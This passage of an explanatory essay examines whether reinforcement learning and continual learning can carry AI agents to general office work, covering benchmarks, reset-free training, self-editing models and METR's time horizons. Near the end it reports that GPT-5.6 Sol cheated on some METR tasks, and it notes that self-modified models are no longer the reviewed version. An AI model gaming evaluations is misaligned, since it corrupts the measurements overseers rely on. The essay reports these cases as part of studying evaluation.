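Feedback on each part of a task can carry much more information than a total score. If a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the model learns only how many it passed, there are 28 possible scores, which carry at most 4.8 bits. If it learns the result of each checkpoint, the maximum is 27 bits. But somebody has to define the checkpoints. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided just over 300 computer tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, drawing on over 67,000 human annotations. Defining checkpoints may be harder in a lawsuit, where even an expert may be unable to say in the third month whether the second month's decisions were good.

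Written feedback can contain even more information. At Ord's rate, a judge's 5,000-token opinion would contain about 15,000 bits, and a model trained only on the verdict would use none of them. Most of those bits concern wording or the facts of the case and would not help anyone argue the next one. Ord similarly notes that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are much more useful than others. The limit on outcome rewards is therefore a strong reason to learn from more than outcomes, but it does not show that learning from few attempts is impossible.

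A standard calculation from statistics shows how little outcomes alone can reveal about one decision. Suppose an investor suspects that a different way of hiring raises a start-up's chance of success from 10% to 12%. To test this, the investor compares two groups of n start-ups. A test with a 5% significance level and 80% power has a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. It needs about

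n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, n is about 3,840. A common correction for the fact that successes come in whole numbers raises it to about 3,940, so the investor needs roughly 3,900 start-ups in each group, or 7,800 in total. If each trial lasts a year, a founder running them one after another would need 7,800 years.

Reinforcement learning updates on weak evidence without testing each change for significance, and the errors cancel out over many updates. But if it learns only from outcomes, it still needs roughly this order of magnitude of attempts to establish reliably that the new hiring method is better. Large effects are much easier to find. Detecting an improvement from 10% to 20% takes about 200 start-ups per group, and detecting one from 10% to 50% takes about 17.

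Human founders have the same problem. They start too few companies to detect a two-point improvement by counting their own successes and failures, so whatever they learn must come from large effects or from something other than the final result.

### Computer use as a test case

The early history of computer use fits Patel's argument less well than it might seem. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024) reported that Anthropic's model scored 14.9% on the desktop test OSWorld, about a fifth of the human level. Many of those tasks use programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP, which anyone can install on a virtual machine and reset, so websites that block bots cannot explain why models did badly on them. Patel himself mentions two other causes: models see little good visual data in pretraining, and video fills the context window quickly.

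Live websites caused some trouble in *OSWorld*. According to XLANG Lab's page for the benchmark, eight of the 369 tasks use Google Drive and can fail during set-up when the network address changes, so testers may leave them out.

By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on a revised version of OSWorld, and the best agent had scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Practice on replayable software probably contributed to these scores, since even the small model that Lv and colleagues trained on generated tasks gained 27 points on OSWorld. But OSWorld's tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes.

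*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It follows a tutorial, finds the right amount among messy receipts, traces the order through an email account and a bank account, and asks the user about a contradiction. While it works, an email arrives that changes what it should do.

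The benchmark runs these tasks on purpose-built versions of 31 websites. This made it possible to set the starting state and check the final one, and avoided the problems of layouts that change, sites that block bots and account histories that nobody can reproduce. Patel's proposed solution was therefore already in place when the first models were tested. In June 2026, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full.

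The benchmark also gives a partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the model passes, and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% by this measure. The two numbers are easy to confuse because Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, ranks models by partial score. Later results include these:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
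|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's makers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | A second run at the same effort setting |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Run by OpenAI on the offline subset |

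Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists two results for Claude Opus 5 without explaining why they differ. The gap between them is larger than the gain from Opus 4.8 to the lower result. Steel.dev warns that an August release changed the tasks and the grading. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that the offline subset has 82 of the 108 tasks. Models have almost certainly improved since June, but by how much is uncertain.

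A partial score is a poor guide to how often a model finishes a task. When Opus 4.8 failed to complete a task, it still passed about 43% of the checkpoints on average. In the better of its two runs, Opus 5 passed about 60% on its unfinished tasks. An expense claim that passes 60% of the checkpoints may be a neatly completed form with the wrong amount, which someone then has to find and correct.

Copies of the websites let models practice repeatedly, but the tasks are still hard. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that models were generally competent with buttons, menus and code. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. Less than 7% of their effort went into finding and fixing their own errors. Raising the step limit did not necessarily help, since GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks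 whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

These failures are consistent with a weaker version of Patel's argument, in which models improve at whatever they can practise but had not yet had enough practice at long office tasks. The rise since June also fits this version, though the laboratories have not published enough about their training to show that copied websites caused it. There is some evidence that the skills carry over to sites nobody copied. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on 100 tasks on live websites. The company built that test itself, and the tasks, such as searching, filling in forms and extracting information, are much simpler than running a business.

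### Working without a reset

Tests of AI agents usually don't carry consequences over from one task to the next, as many jobs do from one day to the next. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), the standard procedure for four common benchmarks is to start every task in a fresh session. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that Gaia2, which tests agents on email, calendars and shopping, runs each scenario in its own isolated container.

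Romain Froger of Meta, who presented Gaia2 in *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), has since studied with co-authors what happens without the reset. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes their paper, *No Reset*, which is under review for a conference. They linked tasks from Gaia2 and SWE-Bench Pro into sequences in which files, conversation history and earlier mistakes carry over. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable in these sequences. Training on whole sequences, which they call Seq-RL, improved reliability, including on kinds of task not in the training. Voss does not report the size of these effects.

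*CRONOS* (2026) measures a similar effect in robotics. It compares control models trained with a reset after each attempt to models trained without resets, and has each perform four tasks in a row. The two groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second, a model called OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained without resets and 26% when trained with them, and the relative gap was even larger by the fourth.

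Earlier work that carries over can also be useful. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, resetting the environment partway through helped agents whose work so far was poor and hurt those whose work was good. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that keeping files and notes between research tasks helped all five agents reach good solutions sooner on average, but did not consistently improve their final results.

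These experiments remove the reset between tasks, but a developer can still restart a whole sequence and run many copies of it. Training on sequences therefore teaches a model to work with the consequences of its earlier mistakes, which any long job requires, but not to learn from a situation that occurs only once.

Resetting a robot's surroundings after each attempt takes special equipment or a person who puts everything back, as Sharma, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Persistent Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*. Robotics researchers have therefore worked for years on learning without such resets. One solution is for the robot to restore its surroundings itself. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), a simulated robot that simply kept trying failed to learn to catch a ball in a cup from below. It succeeded once a second controller learned to restore the starting position after each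 attempt.

Learning by repeated attempts works only if the agent can undo what it did. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training on phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes and does not undo a social media post. A lawyer's statement in court is similarly hard to take back. In the extreme case, which *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) calls single-lifetime learning, the agent has to accomplish the task just once. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (October 2026) reported that even a test environment designed for long stretches of autonomous learning used external resets.

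### What could replace repetition

Supporters of the laboratories' bet reply that a model approaches its first lawsuit with knowledge from an enormous amount of pretraining data, including court decisions, business histories and memoirs. Robotics offers some support, since physical attempts are expensive too. In an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it was never trained. It also did better than most systems built specifically for robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. This is Anthropic's own account, and a robot can usually retry a failed task. Written records are also incomplete. They contain many more explanations of why companies succeeded than reliable evidence of what would have happened if the founders had decided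 differently.

Supporters of the bet also point to learning within a session, which GPT-6 Astra did quickly on ARC-AGI-3. But those games respond immediately to every action. In a lawsuit, the model would have to learn from the judge's questions, the other side's filings and a client's hesitation. It might need no second attempt if such signals are informative enough, but if only the verdict reveals which strategy was right, the model would learn this too late to use it in that case.

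Simulators can cover part of the remaining gap. Questioning a simulated witness a thousand times may teach a model to notice contradictions, but not how a particular witness will react. For trading, a developer can replay years of recorded prices, but there is only one history to replay. If a model tries 1,000 worthless strategies on it, about 50 will look good at the 5% significance level by luck, and the model may learn those instead of a strategy that works next year.

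Comparing the number of attempts that people and models need is also less fair than it looks, because it leaves out most of what each has learned from. A thirty-year-old lawyer may have only ten trials behind her, while a model has made millions of practice attempts. But she also has a brain shaped by evolution and about 175,000 waking hours of experience, much of it spent learning how people bargain, lie and change their minds. She has watched colleagues in court, and they have told her what she did wrong, which taught her far more than ten verdicts could. The model, in turn, has read more law than she ever will.

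Patel's examples are also people selected from a very large number of attempts. He asks what environment could make a model as good as Elon Musk at building a space launch business. Many people have founded companies, most of them far less successfully, and we chose Musk as the example after seeing his results. His success is partly due to selection, though some of it may be skill he acquired from few attempts. A model would need much less sample efficiency to do as well as a typical first-time founder than the comparison with Musk suggests.

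## Learning that lasts after training ends

A language model that has worked on ten legal cases starts the eleventh with the same weights it had at release. Unlike a lawyer, who carries over what she learned, it can use information from the earlier cases only if its harness saved some. The last premise of the laboratories' bet is that a model either retains what it learns after training or doesn't need to.

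Learning that lasts after training ends is usually called continual learning. People use the term for at least four different things, which causes some of the disagreement about whether it is an obstacle.

### Four ways to keep six months of experience

Suppose a woman joins the accounts department of a building company. In her first six months she learns that one supplier sends every invoice twice after its computers crash, and that the finance director wants large payments held until Friday. She also learns to tell which late-paying customers are disorganized and which are about to go bankrupt, though she couldn't easily explain how. A model doing her job could retain this knowledge in four ways.

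The first is a longer context that holds the whole six months. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. If she spends half of them reading at 250 words a minute, she reads 7.5 million words, or roughly 10 million tokens. That is ten times the window of Claude Fable 5.2, without counting phone calls or anything she sees on a screen. A tenfold increase is within reach, but the model would also have to use such a long record well, and models tend to perform worse as their windows fill up.

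The second is written notes, which the harness stores outside the model and retrieves when they seem relevant. For example, the model writes down that the supplier sends duplicates after a crash, and the harness retrieves the note when the supplier's next invoice arrives. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes work well for the duplicate invoices and the Friday rule, but less well for the customers, because somebody has to put the judgement into words first.

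The third is periodic retraining by the developer. The building company sends its records to the laboratory, which trains the next version of the model on them along with older data. The new version comes out some months later and serves all the laboratory's customers, most of whom have never heard of this supplier.

The fourth is to change the model's weights through its own experience. Each night a program trains the company's copy of the model on the day's work and corrections, and the next morning the copy handles duplicate invoices correctly without a note. This is the closest of the four to what happens in the employee's brain, and most researchers mean this kind of learning when they say continual learning is unsolved.

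### Forgetting, and failing to learn

Training a network on new material usually damages what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, traces this finding to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. The effect can occur even in a network with only two weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the first task requires w₁ + w₂ = 2 while the second requires w₁ = 3. Training on the first task from a start at zero raises both weights equally and ends at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1. Training on the second then raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ alone, because the second task doesn't involve it. The sum is now 4, so the weights no longer satisfy the first task. Training on a mixture of the two tasks would have reached w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1, which satisfies both.

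The standard remedy is therefore to mix old examples with new ones, as the developer does in periodic retraining. Another remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing recipes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures forgetting in a language model with 8 billion weights. The model learns three unrelated tasks in a fixed order: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. If R(i, k) is its accuracy on task k after stage i of K stages, the average change in the earlier tasks is

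BWT = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

with the sum running over all tasks but the last. A model that scores 60% on tool use straight after learning it and 45% at the end contributes −15 points.

One of the eight methods in the comparison, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions instead of changing its weights. It raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. The most stable method, SDFT, changes the weights but uses the model from the previous stage as a teacher, which keeps the new model's answers close to the old one's. It was the only method to finish at or above the untrained model's level on all three tasks.

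A model that retains old knowledge well can have trouble updating it. If the finance director moves payments from Friday to Monday, a model that doesn't replace the old schedule will keep paying on Friday. In a test on facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, the methods that steadily accumulated knowledge had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning replaced them best, but it was sensitive to noise in the rewards.

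A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network to tell apart two categories of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then trained the same network on another pair, and so on through thousands of pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score. In an earlier version of the study, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. The later pairs were no harder, but the network had become worse at learning, partly because many of its units had stopped responding to any input.

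Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score for each hidden unit:

utility = average of (size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights)

A unit has a low score if it rarely responds or has little effect on later layers. At regular intervals, the training program picks a few of the lowest-scoring units and gives them new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's current behavior, and it doesn't replace them again until they have had time to become useful. At a rate of one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units gets one new unit every ten steps. Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs as well as ever.

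Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The *Nature* experiment does not establish that, because the image test never retested the networks on earlier pairs. The idea might extend to forgetting, since a program that measures how much each unit matters could protect the important ones and retrain the rest. But the networks were tiny next to a language model, and the study did not involve preserving the result of an expensive pretraining run.

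### Google's sleep method

Google researchers have tried to build protection against forgetting into the network. In an ordinary language model, the attention layers take account of every new token but lose that information when the session ends, while the other layers hold what the model learned in training and don't change afterward. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, puts a chain of layers between these extremes, each updating at its own rate. For example, one layer might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The architecture built on this principle is called Hope.

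The fast blocks still overwrite themselves eventually. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add a phase in which the model takes in nothing new and moves recent knowledge somewhere safer. It starts when a fast block is due for an update, and has three steps:

1. The program works out the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block. It then trains only these, so that the model with the updated fast block gives the same answers as the model before the update. The old version acts as the teacher.
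3. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block.

Only the new weights change in the second step, so the transfer cannot overwrite older knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues found that matching the teacher's probabilities was not enough, because the student had the knowledge but used it poorly. They therefore also reward the student for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher would.

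After the transfer, the model goes through a stage called dreaming. It writes practice texts about its recent material, with some randomly chosen parts of the network switched on to bring in unrelated knowledge. A copy of the model trains on each of the more promising texts. If the copy then does better on a test task, the text earns a reward of 1, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to write more texts like it. In the accounts department, the model might practise overnight on invented invoices from the supplier whose computers crash.

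The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. In one group of tests, the model sorted texts such as bank customers' questions into categories, with new categories added over time. Hope with the transfer step had the highest accuracy on all three data sets, ahead of Hope without it, a model that only kept examples in its context, and an older method that penalizes changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. More rounds of transfer also improved answers to questions about long documents. These tests left out dreaming, so they support only the first half of the method.

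Learning to sort questions into categories is much narrower than learning a job. The method also needs more space over time, because each sleep phase adds weights. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare weights into the model from the start and unlocking them as needed. The fast blocks free up space when they pass their contents on, but the slowest block cannot do this, so a fixed reserve would presumably fill up eventually.

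### A model that edits its own weights

Sleep still relies on ordinary training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that used no ordinary training. Earlier that month, GPT-6 Astra had edited the weights of a much smaller model. In this experiment, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, edited its own weights.

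In each session the model received its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and a Python workspace in which it could read and replace most of its weights. The workspace blocked every tool for training. The model could run itself up to 20 times, either to read its internal states or to compare its answers with and without an edit. One of its tools replaced a weight matrix W with

W − αuuᵀW

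which weakens whatever W contributes along a chosen direction u. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 the contribution disappears. In the main series of sessions, the framework tested the finished edit once on problems the model had not been able to use, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes eight sessions, of which three produced an edit to the model's weights and five ended with the model withdrawing. Two earlier sessions had submitted nothing. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two gained 4.0 points and a statistically insignificant 0.5. The best result is unlikely to be luck, since its p-value is below 0.00001 and ten sessions are too few to produce that by chance.

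Each of the eight sessions started from the model's original weights, so each new edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, which suggests more accumulation than there was. A model that improves by experience would have to build on its earlier edits, and the experiment didn't test that.

The edits also seem to have removed a fault more than they added knowledge. The instructions were to reduce the number of answers lost to the failure found in the initial diagnosis, and the original model often ran out of tokens. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. Astra's most striking edit stopped the same kind of repetition in a smaller model. Learning about a supplier's invoices is different because the weights don't already contain the information.

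In a second task, the model repaired a copy of itself in which noise had replaced eight rows of one matrix. The damaged copy solved nothing, but after the repair it reached 83% of the original's accuracy on image tests. The model had worked out the repair on mathematics problems, yet the repaired copy solved only 33% of problems in that subject, while the intact model solves about 57% of similar problems. The three smaller models in the family could do neither task. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model withdrew its attempts to improve itself, and the 9-billion-weight model cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

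### Measuring what experience adds

A test of continual learning has to separate what a system learned during use from what it could do at the start. Otherwise a strong model that learns nothing may outscore a weaker one that keeps improving.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem. In the other it meets every problem fresh, as if the accounts employee lost her memory each night. The gain is

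gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has captured 25% of the available improvement.

The benchmark has six sequences of problems, each built around something that no model could know from training. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a product review database whose column names are cryptic. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The other sequences include mapping radio channels, forecasting sales and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. Two or three specialists checked that each sequence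 was realistic and that experience ought to help.

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
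| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notepad that the model keeps itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

The best system captured about a quarter of the available improvement. The larger Claude model did no better than the smaller one, so the ability to learn from experience does not always improve with general ability. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory. The results clearly support this for the notepad and the playbook, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history.

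Even the top system hardly improved at poker, at working in an unfamiliar codebase or at comparing studies of disease outbreaks. Systems often failed because they formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. In the database task, part of the measured gain arose because the run without experience, used as the baseline, often scored zero. The sequences are only tens of problems long, and the first round included no system that changes its weights.

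*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks so that a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an earlier task is useful in a later one. It compares these sequences with ordinary ones, where any overlap is accidental. The designed sequences distinguish good memory systems from bad ones much more clearly. In the ordinary sequences, and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. Real jobs fall somewhere between the two kinds of sequence. An accounts department's work, for example, repeats itself more than a random list of tasks does, but it isn't arranged so that earlier tasks help with later ones.

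Memory can make an agent's results worse when the agent applies a lesson to the wrong type of task. In an experiment on repairing code, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) compares one shared memory with separate memories for each type of task. Across 27 randomly ordered sequences, separate memories scored 0.063 points higher than the shared one on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory did slightly worse than never updating.

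### Whether the weights have to change

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues for changing a model's weights instead of relying only on stored context. That context grows with everything the model reads, and he doesn't think it can keep growing through years of work for many users. He also argues that people generalize better because they compress what they experience. An employee who has dealt with 300 late payers no longer remembers each one, but she recognizes the next bankruptcy sooner. A model with a perfect transcript of those 300 cases still has to work out the pattern each time it needs it.

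Notes are also a form of compression, so this argument is strongest for knowledge that is hard to write down. The comparison of eight methods partly supports Patel, concluding that rewriting a model's instructions is insufficient in most of the situations it covers. But GEPA lost the finance skill because it kept revising a single set of instructions. A harness could store one set for finance and another for biology, and the experiment with separate memories suggests this would help. The comparison also found that a written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning both improved on the untrained model when an agent had to deal with the results of its earlier actions.

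Patel also argues that laboratories waste the experience their models gain in deployment. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and almost none of that use improves the model. Yet deployment is the only source of information about what the building company does all day and which mistakes the model tends to make there. This is a good reason to get that experience into the weights eventually, but each copy doesn't have to update itself. A laboratory with permission to use the records could collect them and retrain the model every few months.

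Several researchers go further than Patel. Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and finds it odd that the field needs a special term for it. He and Javed draw the same conclusion from their big world hypothesis, and have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that never stop learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that today's systems leave the learning to human engineers. They propose an architecture that switches on its own between learning by watching and learning by acting. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving the company in January 2026, says that nothing in a model changes when it fails, so it can stay stuck on a problem indefinitely. According to Transformer, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

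These arguments show that an agent should keep learning after its release, but they are less conclusive about where the learning has to be stored. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, and a model with a large enough context could correct a mistake about a supplier in the same way. However, it lacks a way to keep learning like this for years.

By contrast, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that attracts researchers more than it deserves. He expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the economy without continual learning. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it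 seems", but he did not describe the evidence.

Another reply, similar to the one from the commenter on Patel's December essay, is that models could run RLVR on themselves to add the skills they lack. In the accounts department, a model might turn a year of old invoices into practice tasks, use the payments the company eventually approved as the answers, and train a small set of additional weights overnight. This would change the weights, which is also Patel's goal, but people who propose it disagree with him about how much new science is needed. It would probably work for the duplicate invoices. For the customers close to bankruptcy, the company's records might contain only five cases, so the model would again have to learn from a handful of attempts that it cannot repeat.

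Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the most testable forecast, that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, but he didn't define "satisfying". By June, several systems could use notes and a long context to do somewhat better on their fortieth problem than on their first, which may be enough to count. The public evidence is against him if he meant anything close to what an employee learns in six months. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' test captured a quarter of the available gain, and in October *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of office work, still called continual learning a key challenge for current harnesses. *ContinualSkillBench*, with 100 connected tasks in each of five fields, found that working through the tasks in order generally helped, but how much it helped varied greatly between models and fields.

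In the experiments above, the methods that change weights had been applied to models of at most 27 billion weights. A laboratory could have an unpublished solution, and newer models have since overtaken those in the June test. Still, judging by what was public at the end of November 2026, the forecast had not come true.

### Private data, small samples and repeated testing

Even a method that worked perfectly in the laboratory would be awkward to sell, because it would learn from private data. The building company's records contain salaries, bank details and disputes with customers. The company can find and delete these in a notes file, but once they have become small changes to millions of weights, nobody can locate a particular salary or be sure that it has gone. A model that learned from all its users together could also reveal one company's information to another.

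The obvious protection is to give each company its own small set of additional weights. This is practical, since a LoRA adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. But each adapter learns from only one customer. If the employee's manager corrects the model four times a day, six months will produce about 500 corrections. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used that many training examples for each of its three tasks, whereas the 500 from the accounts department are spread over dozens of duties, and some corrections are wrong or reflect the manager's mood. Pooling corrections from a thousand companies would supply enough data, but it would bring back the privacy problem and mix in contradictory rules.

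Users may also teach a model things it shouldn't learn. Transformer points out that if all feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning ones might make it forget its original training. If a model learns from the invoices it reads, a supplier could also write invoices in order to train it.

Testing is the hardest of these problems. A laboratory now tests a model before release and then serves the same weights to everyone. The Rio Times notes that a model that has edited itself is no longer the version that passed review. Fan and colleagues ask that every such model be evaluated for safety and performance, and that a person confirm it before anyone uses it. If 10,000 customers each had a copy that updated nightly, that would mean 10,000 evaluations a day. At $30 each, about the price of one run of the top system on Continual Learning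 Bench, they would cost $300,000 a day, before paying anyone to read the results. A laboratory could test only a sample, or only the copies whose answers to a few standard questions had shifted noticeably, but then some customers would be using a model that nobody had checked.

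## What evidence would show progress

Testing is hard even when a model's weights stay fixed, because a high score can leave all six premises of the laboratories' bet in doubt. Suppose a model completes 95% of 500 refund tasks in a simulated shop. The designers chose refunds because a program can check the shop's records, so the result isn't evidence that the model can do work that is hard to check. People built the shop, so the result doesn't show that machines could build one. If the model had practised on thousands of tasks from the same generator, its score doesn't show that it can transfer what it learned to other kinds of task or learn from few attempts. The harness gave the model a list of tools and a summary of the refund policy, so it didn't have to work out any rules. The designers reset the shop after every task, so the model didn't have to remember anything from earlier tasks.

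A shop might reasonably buy the model because of this score, but evidence about general intelligence would have to come from a different kind of test.

### What a better test needs

First, the test needs environments that the developer has never seen. Holding back a few tasks is not enough if they come from the same generator as the training tasks. A better test holds out a whole family of environments, such as clinics' booking systems for a model that trained on shops. Keeping them private is difficult, because testing a model on the developer's servers gives the developer the tasks. An environment is therefore only certain to be new the first time someone uses it.

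Final scores also don't show how a model reached them. One model might get 60% of a laboratory's slides right from the start and never improve, while another starts at 20% and reaches 60% after 40 corrections. A learning curve, which plots the score against the number of examples, shows this difference and allows a direct comparison with people. If a new technician recognizes macrophages after 40 corrections and the model takes 10,000 labelled images to do as well, the model needs 250 times as many examples. Testing both again a week later, with the model in a fresh session, would show how much each had retained.

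The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks in workspaces containing emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents with leading models failed to fully complete four in ten tasks. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts in a harness called Pi but only 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi and lost to it in Claude Code. A company could put either model first by publishing only one of these comparisons, so a fair test runs every model in the same harnesses and reports all the results.

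ShellBench also checks whether agents cause harm while completing a task. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one case, agents overlooked in 79.5% of attempts that someone had to collect a child from school, a mistake that a test with a tidy simulated calendar might not have revealed.

A human baseline is useful only if readers know who took the test. Someone who wrote a program might fix a bug in it in ten minutes, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the code might take two hours. A model that takes one hour is faster than the second person but slower than the first. Evaluators should give the people in the baseline the same instructions and tools as the model, and report how much those people already knew about the task.

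The last requirement is cost, which should include the work of checking the result. If failed attempts are repeated independently and the checker catches every failure, the average cost of a finished task is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / pass rate

If each attempt costs $20 and each check costs $50, a finished task costs about $152 at a pass rate of 46% and $87.50 at 80%. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, even a high pass rate may save little money.

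### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure that compares models with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly programming tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

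P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, and it will still fail at some tasks that take a person five minutes.

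In 2026 models reached the limit of what this scale can reliably measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

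The next problem was cheating. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. Such a wide range is possible because, near the end of the scale, a few long tasks determine the result. Solving the curve for h gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

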